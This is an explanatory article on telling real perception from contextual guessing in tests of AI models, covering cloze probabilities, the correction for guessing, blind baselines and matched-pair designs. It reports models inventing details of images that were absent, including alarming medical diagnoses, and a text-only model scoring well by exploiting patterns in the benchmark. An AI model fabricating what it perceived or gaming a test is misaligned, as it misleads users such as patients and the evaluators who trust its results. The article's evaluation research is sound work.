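# Telling Perception from Contextual Guessing in Tests of AI Models

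## Two ways to reach a right answer

Tests of perception in AI models count how often a model correctly answers questions about an input, such as a photograph, a recording or an encoded message. A model can answer correctly without using the input if the wording of the question, the answer options or the rest of a sentence makes the answer easy to guess. Psychologists met the same problem much earlier, in experiments on people who read briefly flashed words or listened to speech in noise, and many of the methods for telling perception from guessing began there.

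Suppose that a page carries this sentence, with its last word out of focus:

> The baby's face puckered when she ate something ▒▒▒▒.

A reader can identify the last word as "sour" by looking at it, if enough of the letter shapes survive the blur, or can guess it from the rest of the sentence without looking, since few other things make a baby's face pucker. Most readers probably do some of each, making out a short word with no tall letters and using the sentence to work out which word it is.

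The blurred word is the input being tested. Context is everything else available, which here means the other eight words. In a test of a model, it also includes the question and any answer options. The prior is what the reader expects before taking the input into account, based partly on the context and partly on a lifetime of reading (for a model, on training). Contextual guessing means reaching an answer from context and priors without using the input. Perception, in the functional sense that such tests can measure, means producing an answer that depends on what the input contains, in the way the task requires. This definition implies nothing about experience. It suggests testing a reader by printing "salty" under the blur instead of "sour", leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes to "salty".

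Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising expectations in the light of evidence, describes how the two sources ought to combine:

P(word | blur, context) ∝ P(blur | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right measures how well the smudge fits a given word, and the second is the prior. If the print is completely blurred, the smudge fits every word equally well, so the prior alone determines the answer. The prior hardly matters when the print is sharp, because only one word fits.

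In 1964 the psychologists Tulving, Mandler and Baumal gave readers zero, two, four or eight words of context, then flashed a target word for a longer or shorter time, varying the two separately. More context and longer exposure each raised the share of correct answers. Higuchi and Suzumura report in *Effect of the Context of HIRAGANA Words* that readers given eight words of context scored 16% even at an exposure of zero milliseconds. Those correct answers were purely contextual guesses, since there was no word to see. In *The influence of exposure duration and context length on word recall*, Bradley-Garcia, Doucet and colleagues repeated the experiment with 58 people and exposures from about 17 to 117 milliseconds, and again found both effects.

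### How guessable a word is

The usual measure of guessability comes from the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953. Taylor deleted words from a passage at regular intervals and asked people to fill the gaps. According to *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026), his original purpose was to measure how readable a text is, and the name alludes to "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the way people mentally complete an unfinished shape. Psychologists now use the same task to score single words. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it when asked to complete a sentence with that word missing.

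For *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) had at least 100 people per sentence type the first word that came to mind. The baby sentence is one of theirs, and 94% of participants wrote "sour". The same word can be much more predictable in one of their sentences than in another. "Song" has a cloze probability of 0.81 at the end of "To honor her deceased uncle, the niece sang a", but 0.03 at the end of "The competition started when they heard the". If "song" were blurred equally in both sentences, it would be equally hard to see, but a reader could name it in the first without seeing anything. A reader who names it in the second has very probably seen some of the word.

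Experimenters can tighten the comparison by also keeping the neighbouring words constant. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes 216 sentence triplets built this way. One triplet contrasts "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class" with "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class", which differ only in their opening words. Averaged over all the triplets, people guessed the target word about 91% of the time in the most predictable version and 1% in the least predictable one.

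A word can have a low cloze probability because people expect no particular word or because they expect a different one. Few people would complete "she enjoyed showing people her newly installed" with "refrigerator", but few would agree on any other word either. In a sentence about a woman who shuts the window and then locks the "refrigerator", nearly everyone expects "door". A guesser would strongly favour the wrong word in the second sentence, so its error is informative.

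Language models are strong guessers because their training consists largely of predicting the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing, which Nair and Oh describe as a "cloze-like task". In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared human guesses, taken from the norms of Peelle and colleagues, with those of Pythia, a family of small open models. The larger models generally matched people better. Given "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the largest ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest, followed by the fragments "h" and "was", which may be the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". A much smaller one had "new" and "pest" among its top five. Even the largest model matched people only loosely, giving a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people supplied. But that model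 has 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the trend with size is more informative than the level of agreement.

Human norms can also understate what a model can guess. A model has processed far more text than any participant in a cloze study and, as Nair and Oh point out, can make predictions that average readers cannot. A sentence that people find unpredictable may be easy for a model that was trained on it or on something similar. Choosing low-cloze sentences therefore reduces the problem of guessing but may not eliminate it, so a tester also needs to know how often the particular model guesses right.

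### The correction for guessing

Given a guess rate, simple algebra yields an estimate of how much the model perceived. Let p be the share of items that it perceives, and suppose that it answers all of those correctly. On the remaining share, 1 − p, it guesses, and a proportion g of the guesses are right. Its accuracy A is then

A = p + (1 − p)g

Subtracting g from both sides gives A − g = p(1 − g), and so

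p = (A − g) / (1 − g)

On a test with two options per question, guessing succeeds half the time (g = 0.50). If a model scores 70% (A = 0.70), the formula gives p = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, so the model may have perceived well under half of the material. Out of 100 items, it would perceive 40 and guess at the other 60, getting 30 of those right, for a total of 70.

School testing has long used this formula. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-choice test gets 25 − 12/4 = 22. If nobody leaves a question blank and g equals 1/C, this is the same correction as the one above, counted in items instead of shares. Vision scientists also use it. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50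 observers* applies it to letter recognition, where one data set offered 25 possible letters, so the guess rate was only 0.04. At that rate the correction only lowers a raw score of 70% to 69%, but it matters a great deal when there are few options.

AI benchmarks use the same idea. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on the audiovisual arts, adjusts the score on each single-answer question for its number of options. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test on industrial machines, random answering earns 0.5 in some formats and 0.25 in others, so a raw score of 0.5 is evidence of ability only in the latter.

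Both of these set g to the success rate of a random pick, which is usually too low for a language model. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about videos. The model scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it, against 20% for random picks. Putting g = 0.20 into the formula gives p = 0.76, while g = 0.476 gives p = 0.63, which is 13 points lower.

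Even the right overall guess rate is not enough. The derivation needs the success rate of guesses on the items that the model failed to perceive, and what a tester can measure is the rate over all items. The two are equal if perceiving an item is independent of being able to guess it. Consider a test of 100 items in which the context gives away 50 answers and is useless for the other 50, so that g = 0.50, and a reader who really perceives 40 items:

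| Which 40 items the reader perceives | Items right | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 guessable and 20 unguessable | 70 | 0.40 |
| 40 guessable | 50 | 0.00 |
| 40 unguessable | 90 | 0.80 |

The true value is 0.40 in every row, but the formula returns zero in the middle row because the reader perceives only what the context already revealed.

The assumption is likely to fail for two reasons. Familiar things in ordinary settings tend to be easy both to recognise and to guess, which pushes results towards the middle row. Context also seems to help perception itself. Peelle and colleagues cite a long line of studies in which people process an expected stimulus more easily than an unexpected one.

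The formula also doesn't account for partial information. A reader who makes out only the initial "s" of the blurred word, and picks "sour" over "pungent" for that reason, has neither fully perceived the word nor guessed it from context alone. Frary gives an equivalent example from an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-choice questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong and score 1⅔ points after the correction, which is meant to give students who know no answers an average of zero. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from the Educational Testing Service, lists partial knowledge and lack of independence among the factors that weaken the mathematical model.

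The formula is based on high-threshold theory, in which an observer either detects a thing or guesses at random. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* contrasts this with signal detection theory, which attributes bias instead to how much evidence an observer requires before answering. The correction is best treated as a rough estimate, but it is still a better guide than raw accuracy, which is what the formula gives when g is zero.

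### Why the two routes look alike in a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, an image encoder (a neural network trained on pictures) divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A second, smaller network converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then receives the image and the question as a single sequence, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the answer, and repeats. Other designs bring the image in at a different point but still use one text generator to produce the answer. Because that generator can produce a fluent reply from the question alone, the text of an answer may not reveal whether the model relied heavily on the image or ignored it.

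Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, give the example of a bar chart on which China has a larger population than South Korea. A model that answers "China" may have compared the bars or recalled the fact. When Lee and colleagues moved from a standard chart-reading test to a version with randomised data, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 66%. They point out that a model might read the altered chart correctly and then answer from memory anyway, so the lost 14 points are not necessarily answers GPT-5.5 had recalled without reading the chart. If models do this, the correction for guessing has a further problem, because it assumes that a model reports whatever it perceives.

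### When the difference matters

A good guesser and a good perceiver can earn the same score on a test made up of typical items. Their scores differ on unusual items, where the input is most needed. In information theory, a word with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information. By the cloze figures above, "sour" at the end of the baby sentence carries about 0.09 bits, so a reader who never sees it loses almost nothing, while "song" at the end of the competition sentence carries about 5 bits. A guesser therefore does worst on the items where the input adds the most information. People seldom consult a chart or a scan to confirm what they could have assumed, so a high score on predictable items is poor grounds for relying on a model to read one.

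A reader is right to use context when the letters are unclear. If a smudge fits "sour" and "soup" equally well, a reader who lets the sentence decide will make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. But the same reasoning can lead to an error when the printed word is an unlikely one. About 1% of participants completed the baby sentence with "salty", so by Bayes' rule the visible letters must favour "salty" over "sour" by more than 94 to 1 before a reader should report it. If the print is too faint to provide that much evidence, a sensible reader will get the sentence wrong.

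Whether this counts against the reader depends on what the score is for. If the goal is accurate transcripts of ordinary letters, A is the right measure, since every correct guess helps. Finding out whether a model can read a faded serial number requires something closer to p, which a test full of sentences like the one about the baby will not provide.

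## Removing the input

A tester can measure how often a model guesses right by removing the image or recording and keeping the questions, answer options and instructions the same. Any correct answers then come from context, priors and luck. The share of correct answers is the model's blind accuracy, which is used as the guess rate g in the correction for guessing.

Researchers have long used question-only baselines in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) recount that Goyal and colleagues found in 2017 that models could answer from the question text alone, and that Agrawal and colleagues exposed the same weakness in 2018 by testing models on data where questions and answers were related differently than in training.

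*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a text-only version of Llama 3 answered two college exam questions that come with pictures. In the first, the task is to name the group that most supported the Grange, which a standing figure represents in a political cartoon. Llama 3 chose "Western farmers". The Grange was an American farmers' organisation, so the answer doesn't depend on the drawing. The second question requires labelling a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3 replied that it did not see the image, then picked the option that listed the five stages in their usual order.

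### Describing a missing image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) gave leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a wide range of tests with the images removed. They first checked whether the models would mention that an image was missing.

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. One example is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The tested models received each question on its own, with "Answer based on the image" added to a few that would also have made sense as general questions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

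On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues added a common type of evaluation instruction, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

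The group also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals, and the common ones included heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming and baseless diagnosis. But each prompt began by falsely stating that an image was attached, which gave the model a reason to assume there was one.

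Later studies also found high mirage rates. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models on a collection that included unrelated and blank images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that cut the rate on blank and mismatched images from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the trained models also refused to answer some questions when the image was valid. The method adjusts only the language model, so the tendency to answer without evidence is at least partly separate from the quality of the image encoder.

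A mirage shows that a model will answer without an image, but not what it does with an image it is given. A mirage rate also can't serve as the guess rate g, because questions about images that don't exist have no correct answers.

### How much accuracy remains

To measure blind accuracy, Asadi and colleagues ran six established benchmarks with and without the images or video. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They left the prompts unchanged, so the blind versions still referred to an image, and most prompts required the model to select exactly one option. Without the visual input, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with it. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

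These percentages, which the group calls mirage scores, are blind accuracy divided by full accuracy. Lucky guesses raise this ratio. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it had extracted nothing from the text.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, remove this credit by subtracting the success rate of random picks, c, from both scores:

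corrected ratio = (blind accuracy − c) / (full accuracy − c)

For a small open model, the raw ratios on the BLINK and MathVerse benchmarks were almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. After the subtraction, they were 0.27 and 0.66, so most of the model's above-chance performance on BLINK needed the images, while most of it on MathVerse did not.

The same subtraction lowers the figures in *Mirage* but does not overturn them. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 correctly (43.8%) without the images and scored 61.5% with them, a ratio of 0.71. Random guessing scores 22.0%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 0.55. Text alone still yields over half of the above-chance performance.

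Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model on every benchmark, blind accuracy was greater than the accuracy gained from images. Their own results contain two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, it scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points.

A model's accuracy without images may reveal little about its ability to use them. The more recent *HumanVQA* (2026) tested a range of models on 960 questions with and without the pictures. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with them and 54.3% without, while InternVL2.5-1B, a much older and smaller model, scored 75.9% and 52.6%. Their scores differed by 1.7 percentage points without the pictures and 12.5 points with them.

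### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to answer from text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers, without the images, from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen in training, this "super-guesser" outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

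The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. But the super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could have learned the question writers' habits, such as which findings tend to be the correct option. Radiologists learn to read X-rays instead, and knowing those habits wouldn't help them with a patient. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a computer can diagnose from text, but it does show that a model can score higher than radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

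### Telling the model to guess

A model's accuracy without the image depends on how the tester words the request. In what Asadi and colleagues call mirage mode, the prompt gives no hint that the image is missing. In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess and give a reason. It was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks they compared. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher in mirage mode on 23, higher in guess mode on five, and the same in both on two.

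Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model in mirage mode uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which is some evidence that such patterns exist. Both benchmarks are public, so the model's training data may have included their questions.

The drop in guess mode could also have a simpler cause. The added sentences conflicted with the system prompt before them, which still told GPT-5.1 to answer from the image, and the request for a reason may have changed how it answered. Asadi and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, and they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

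Whatever the cause, mirage mode gives the better value of g, because the correction for guessing should use how often a model guesses correctly during an ordinary test, when it hasn't been told that an image is missing. Using the lower figure from guess mode would make the model appear to perceive more than it does.

The difference also matters to people who use blind models to filter out easy questions. In *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 93% without the images on a first version of their questions. In that version the correct option was nearly twice as long as the wrong ones, and general biology knowledge was often enough to eliminate the others. They therefore had one language model answer each question without its image and explain how, and another rewrite the question to defeat that strategy. Asadi and colleagues cite this as an example of filtering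 in guess mode. Even after the rewriting, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images, not far below the 50.3% that biologists scored with the images on questions that other biologists had written. This may be partly because GPT-5.1 is stronger than the models that did the filtering.

### Applying the correction

With blind accuracy as g, the correction for guessing gives an estimate of p, the share of questions on which GPT-5.1 perceived what it needed. On MMMU-Pro it answered 829 of 1,730 correctly without images, or 47.92%, and scored 76.0% with them:

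p = (0.760 − 0.4792) / (1 − 0.4792) ≈ 0.54

On MicroVQA the corresponding figures are 43.76% and 61.5%:

p = (0.615 − 0.4376) / (1 − 0.4376) ≈ 0.32

Asadi and colleagues propose a second procedure, B-Clean, which offers a check on these estimates. It runs every model in a comparison without images, removes each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then tests all the models with images on the remaining questions. When they applied it to three models, 428 questions remained in MMMU-Pro, 514 of the 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 in MicroVQA. The table shows their results beside the estimates of p.

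| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images | Estimate of p | With images, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 54% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 37% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 66% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 39% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 33% | 39.1% |
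| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 64% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 34% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 54% | 23.2% |

The formula assumes that whether GPT-5.1 can perceive an answer is independent of whether it can guess it. If so, the model would perceive the same share of the cleaned questions as of the full set, and its cleaned score would be at least p, or somewhat higher if a few fresh guesses succeed. The MMMU-Pro result is consistent with this, since the cleaned score is 67.1% and p is 54%. On MicroVQA, the cleaned score is less than half of p, so the assumption must be wrong there.

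With images, GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right, but only 37 of them were among the 240 that remained after the cleaning. Most of the questions it got right were therefore ones that at least one model could answer without the images. GPT-5.1 was right on about 75% of the removed questions and 15% of the remaining ones, compared with 79% and 67% on MMMU-Pro.

This resembles the case of a reader who perceives only the words that can be guessed from context, for whom the formula gives too low a figure. GPT-5.1 may therefore have perceived more than 32% of MicroVQA, with much of that perception occurring on questions that could also be guessed. Or it may have perceived very little and relied on the text throughout. Either would produce a low score after cleaning.

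The 15.4% score is lower than the 22.0% expected from random picks, and poor perception alone would not push a score below chance. Cleaning selects questions that each blind model got wrong. If a model still tends to pick the same wrong options when it has the image, it will score below chance. Burgess and colleagues' rewriting probably adds to this effect, because it was meant to produce wrong options that language models tend to choose.

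Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key were wrong for 5% of the original MicroVQA questions (52 questions), a model that knew the true answers would be marked wrong on all of them, with or without the image. Those questions could then survive the cleaning and make up a fifth of what remained. Question writers checked every item in MicroVQA, so the real error rate may be much lower, but cleaning would still raise it.

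### How much of the cleaning is luck

B-Clean removes a question if any model answers it correctly blind, so it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, all three would miss about 51% of the questions (0.8³), and B-Clean would remove the other 49%. With four options, it would remove about 58%. B-Clean actually removed between 74% and 77%, so random guessing could account for well over half of the removals on a benchmark with four or five options.

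The exact figure depends on the number of answer options, which is not always clear. MedXpertQA-MM has five. Asadi and colleagues say MicroVQA also has five, but Burgess and colleagues report a random score of 22.0%, and five options would give 20%, so some questions must have fewer. Random picking would remove about 52% of MicroVQA.

The discrepancy is larger for MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues describe it as a four-option test, but Yue and colleagues expanded most questions to ten options and included a four-option version only for comparison. Random guessing scores 12.8% on the ten-option version, so three random guessers would remove about a third of the questions.

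The MMMU-Pro scores with images may come from the harder, official version of the test. The official score averages two settings, the ten-option questions and screenshots of them. Google published 81% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. Asadi and colleagues give the same number, though the match could be a coincidence. If they compared official scores with blind scores on four options, the subtraction mixes an easier test with a harder one, and the estimates of p for MMMU-Pro are too low. That would also explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed at 68% after the cleaning removed every question it had answered blind.

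The limited overlap between the models' correct answers also suggests luck. If a question's wording gave the answer away, all three models would tend to get it right, and together they would remove few more questions than the best model alone. On MicroVQA the best blind model got 45% right, but the three together removed 77%, close to the 79% that models with the same blind scores would have removed if their successes were unrelated. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks. They removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro, compared with 82% and 85% if their successes were unrelated.

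GPT-5.1's blind score of 44% on MicroVQA is twice the chance level, so luck can't explain all of its correct answers. If it worked out some answers from the text and guessed the rest at random, with a 22% success rate, about 165 of its 456 correct blind answers would be lucky. Removing those questions wouldn't favour any particular kind of question, but it would make the remaining set smaller and the scores less precise. The problem grows with the number of models. If a question is removed whenever any model answers it correctly, ten models guessing at random would remove 89% of a five-option test.

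Yue and colleagues used a more cautious rule when they built MMMU-Pro. They ran four text-only models ten times on each question and dropped the question if at least three models were right in more than half their runs. A model guessing at random among four options would pass that mark only about 2% of the time, and three such models would almost never all pass it on the same question. But the rule keeps questions that only one model can answer without the image.

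Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean scores are relative to the models being compared. Cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that guessing had partly inflated the original scores. But the changes were small. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place by a margin of about five questions on MMMU-Pro and about ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning.

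### Open-ended questions

Singla and colleagues found much lower blind accuracy. They collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image, in addition to the original. Gemini based three of the new questions on the original question or on smaller questions about the image. It wrote the fourth and hardest from the image alone. The tested models had to write their own answers, and another language model compared these with the answer key.

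Without the images, six small open models scored between about 1% and 9% on every set. Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of them, fell from 69.3% to 8.7% on the original questions. Because its guess rate is so low, the correction lowers its score with images only from 69% to an estimated 66%.

The results probably differ from those in *Mirage* partly because the questions had no answer options, and a random answer to an open-ended question is almost never right. The models also differed. Singla and colleagues did not run the blind test on the proprietary models, partly because of cost, and larger models can draw on more knowledge when they guess. Refusals may have lowered the scores too. A model would have been marked wrong for replying that it couldn't see an image, while the prompts in *Mirage* pressed models to choose an answer.

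Open-ended questions don't always prevent guessing. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, kept about three quarters of its open-ended accuracy on a set of ordinary visual reasoning questions when they removed the images. Without images, it scored zero on a task of reading the coordinates of a named point in a plot, where the text contains no clue to the point's location.

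With the images present, every model in Singla and colleagues' comparison scored lower on the new questions than on the originals, and scores were lowest on the hardest set. The blind test is evidence against explaining these drops mainly by guessing that the original phrasings allowed and the harder ones prevented. Qwen3.5-9B scored 27 points lower on the hardest set than on the originals, but it could answer only 8.7% of the originals without the images. Even if it had guessed all of those answers and lost them all on the hardest set, about 18 points of the drop would need another explanation.

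Greater difficulty is one possible explanation. Claude rated the original questions at about 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty and the hardest set at 4.07. Many questions in that set may also have been unclear. Human reviewers corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's proposed answers to 42.8% of them, compared with 12% to 22% in the other sets. Singla and colleagues used the corrected answers for scoring, but questions that the model that wrote them so often answered wrong are a doubtful test of perception.

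The size of the drop is also uncertain. Singla and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.6 an overall score of 31.6% on the hardest set, but its scores in the six categories, weighted by the number of questions, average 47.6%. The two figures also differ by 16 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini. They agree for several small open models, which still do much worse on the hardest set than on the original questions.

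### Splitting a test by the blind answer

The difference between two averages can hide which answers changed. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, split the questions in a music test by whether the model chose the right answer from the text alone, then compared its accuracy on the two groups when it was given the audio.

One music test uses 400 ten-second recordings, each with true captions and false ones that swap a property between two instruments. If the recording has a distorted guitar and a clean piano, the false caption describes a clean guitar and a distorted piano. Other pairs swap which instrument plays the melody or which comes in first. Both captions use the same words, but one is often more typical of music in general, so a model can do better than chance without the audio.

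The results for Qwen2-Audio, which accepts recordings and text, were as follows:

| Property | Without audio | With audio | With audio, text-only choice right | With audio, text-only choice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 68% | 64% | 65% | 62% |
| Melody or accompaniment | 68% | 72% | 86% | 42% |
| Order of entry | 57% | 69% | 92% | 38% |

In terms of Bayes' rule, the split changes the prior but leaves the evidence from the audio much the same, so a model that relied on the recording would do about equally well in the last two columns. Qwen2-Audio did so for timbre. For the other two properties, its accuracy depended heavily on whether its text-only choice was right, and when that choice was wrong, it did worse than a coin toss.

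The overall averages make the model look better. For order of entry, audio raised accuracy from 57% to 69%, and the correction for guessing would imply that Qwen2-Audio perceived 27% of the pairs. Cheng and Lerch prefer to give the two groups equal weight in the average, so that a helpful prior in one cancels a harmful prior in the other. This "prior-balanced accuracy" was between 63% and 65% for all three properties, which still suggests that the model got some information from the audio.

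A stricter test casts doubt on that for the order in which instruments enter. Cheng and Lerch made 300 pairs of mixes by silencing one of two instruments for the first five seconds, so that each instrument came in first in one of the mixes. Each caption was true of one mix and false of the other, so favoring one caption regardless of the audio could not raise the score. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.7% to 57.6%, which includes chance. Cheng and Lerch point out that the edited mixes differ from ordinary recordings, so the mixes may also have been harder for the model.

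The split has its own weakness, because it changed the form of the question as well as the input. Qwen2-Audio judged one caption at a time, answering yes or no, when it had the audio, but chose between two captions when it didn't. This difference may be why adding the audio appeared to lower its accuracy on timbre.

### Answerable blind or answered blind

Removing the input shows whether a model can answer a question without it, but not how the model answers when the input is present. For example, a model that receives the Grange cartoon may identify the standing figure from the drawing, or it may ignore the drawing and recall who joined the Grange. It will answer "Western farmers" either way.

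GPT-5.1 got about 1,315 MMMU-Pro questions right with images and 829 without. Taking these scores at face value, it got at least 486 questions right with images that it had got wrong without them, and apart from luck, it needed the images for those. It may have used the images for all of the other 829 correct answers or for none of them. The images could therefore account for correct answers on anywhere from 28% to 76% of all the questions. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and a blind score cannot narrow that range. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages inside a model, accordingly treats comparing the model's answers with and without the image as only a proxy for what happens when the image is present.

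## Changing the input while the context stays the same

To find out whether a model uses an image, a tester can keep the question the same, change the part of the image that determines the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changes too. For example, the tester can print "salty" instead of "sour" under the blur. Psychologists developed the method around 1970 to settle a dispute about reading.

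### A choice between two letters

People who see a string of letters for a few hundredths of a second can name more of the letters if the string is a word. Letters may be easier to perceive in a word, or readers may perceive equally little in both cases and fill the gaps by guessing. Someone who makes out W, O and R can narrow the fourth letter down to a few possibilities, which is impossible with a nonsense string.

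In 1969 the psychologist Gerald Reicher published an experiment in which guessing from context did not help readers. He flashed a word such as WORD, replaced it with a masking pattern, and asked readers whether D or K had appeared in the last position. Both letters complete a word, so a reader who has seen only WOR can only guess and will be right half the time. The readers didn't know in advance which position he would test. *Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970) reports that they chose correctly about 8 percentage points more often after a word than after a single letter or a nonsense string.

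In Reicher's design, a reader who missed a letter might pick the more common word, which would raise the score if the experimenter happened to show common words more often. Wheeler prevented this by testing both words of each pair. Some readers saw READ and others saw HEAD, and both groups chose between R and H. Favouring READ helps when the word is READ and hurts equally when it is HEAD, so a reader who relies on that preference averages 50%.

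The 36 readers in Wheeler's experiment were right 76.1% of the time with words and 66.1% with single letters. Corrected for a 50% guess rate, these scores become 52% and 32%. Wheeler also tested other explanations for the gap. It was still 8 points when the two choices appeared a second or two after the word, which gave readers time to finish recognising it. The greater familiarity of words doesn't fully explain the gap either, because A and I are common words themselves, yet readers recognised them better inside longer words (79.3%) than alone (65.6%).

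The letters W, O and R carry no information about whether the next letter is D or K, yet readers chose between the two more accurately when those letters were present. Guessing from knowledge of English can't explain this, so the context must have helped readers extract information from the tested letter or retain it. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, proposed a mechanism for extraction in which partly recognised letters activate detectors for words, which send activation back to the letters. A 1973 experiment by Mezrich suggests that retention matters too. The advantage of words disappeared when readers had to say what they had seen out loud before the choices appeared, perhaps because naming a single letter makes it as easy to remember as a word.

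On either account, the readers perceived the tested letter in the functional sense, because their answers depended on whether it was a D or a K. Readers can use context without penalty, but they get no credit for answers that context alone could produce.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

For a vision-language model, the counterpart of WORD and WORK is a pair of similar images and one question that has a different answer for each. The question might be "Is the umbrella open?", with an open umbrella in one image and a closed one in the other. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and is right once, so it scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs. A model that answers at random each time would get 25% of the pairs right.

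Suppose that a model perceives the difference in a share p of the pairs and gives the same answer to both images in the rest. Its accuracy on single items is

A = p + (1 − p)/2

while its score on pairs is simply p. If p is 0.40, the model gets 70% of the items and 40% of the pairs. The correction for guessing would also give 40%, but matched pairs don't need its assumption that perceiving an item is independent of being able to guess it. A model that ignores the images gets exactly one of the two right in every pair, so no pair is easier to guess than another.

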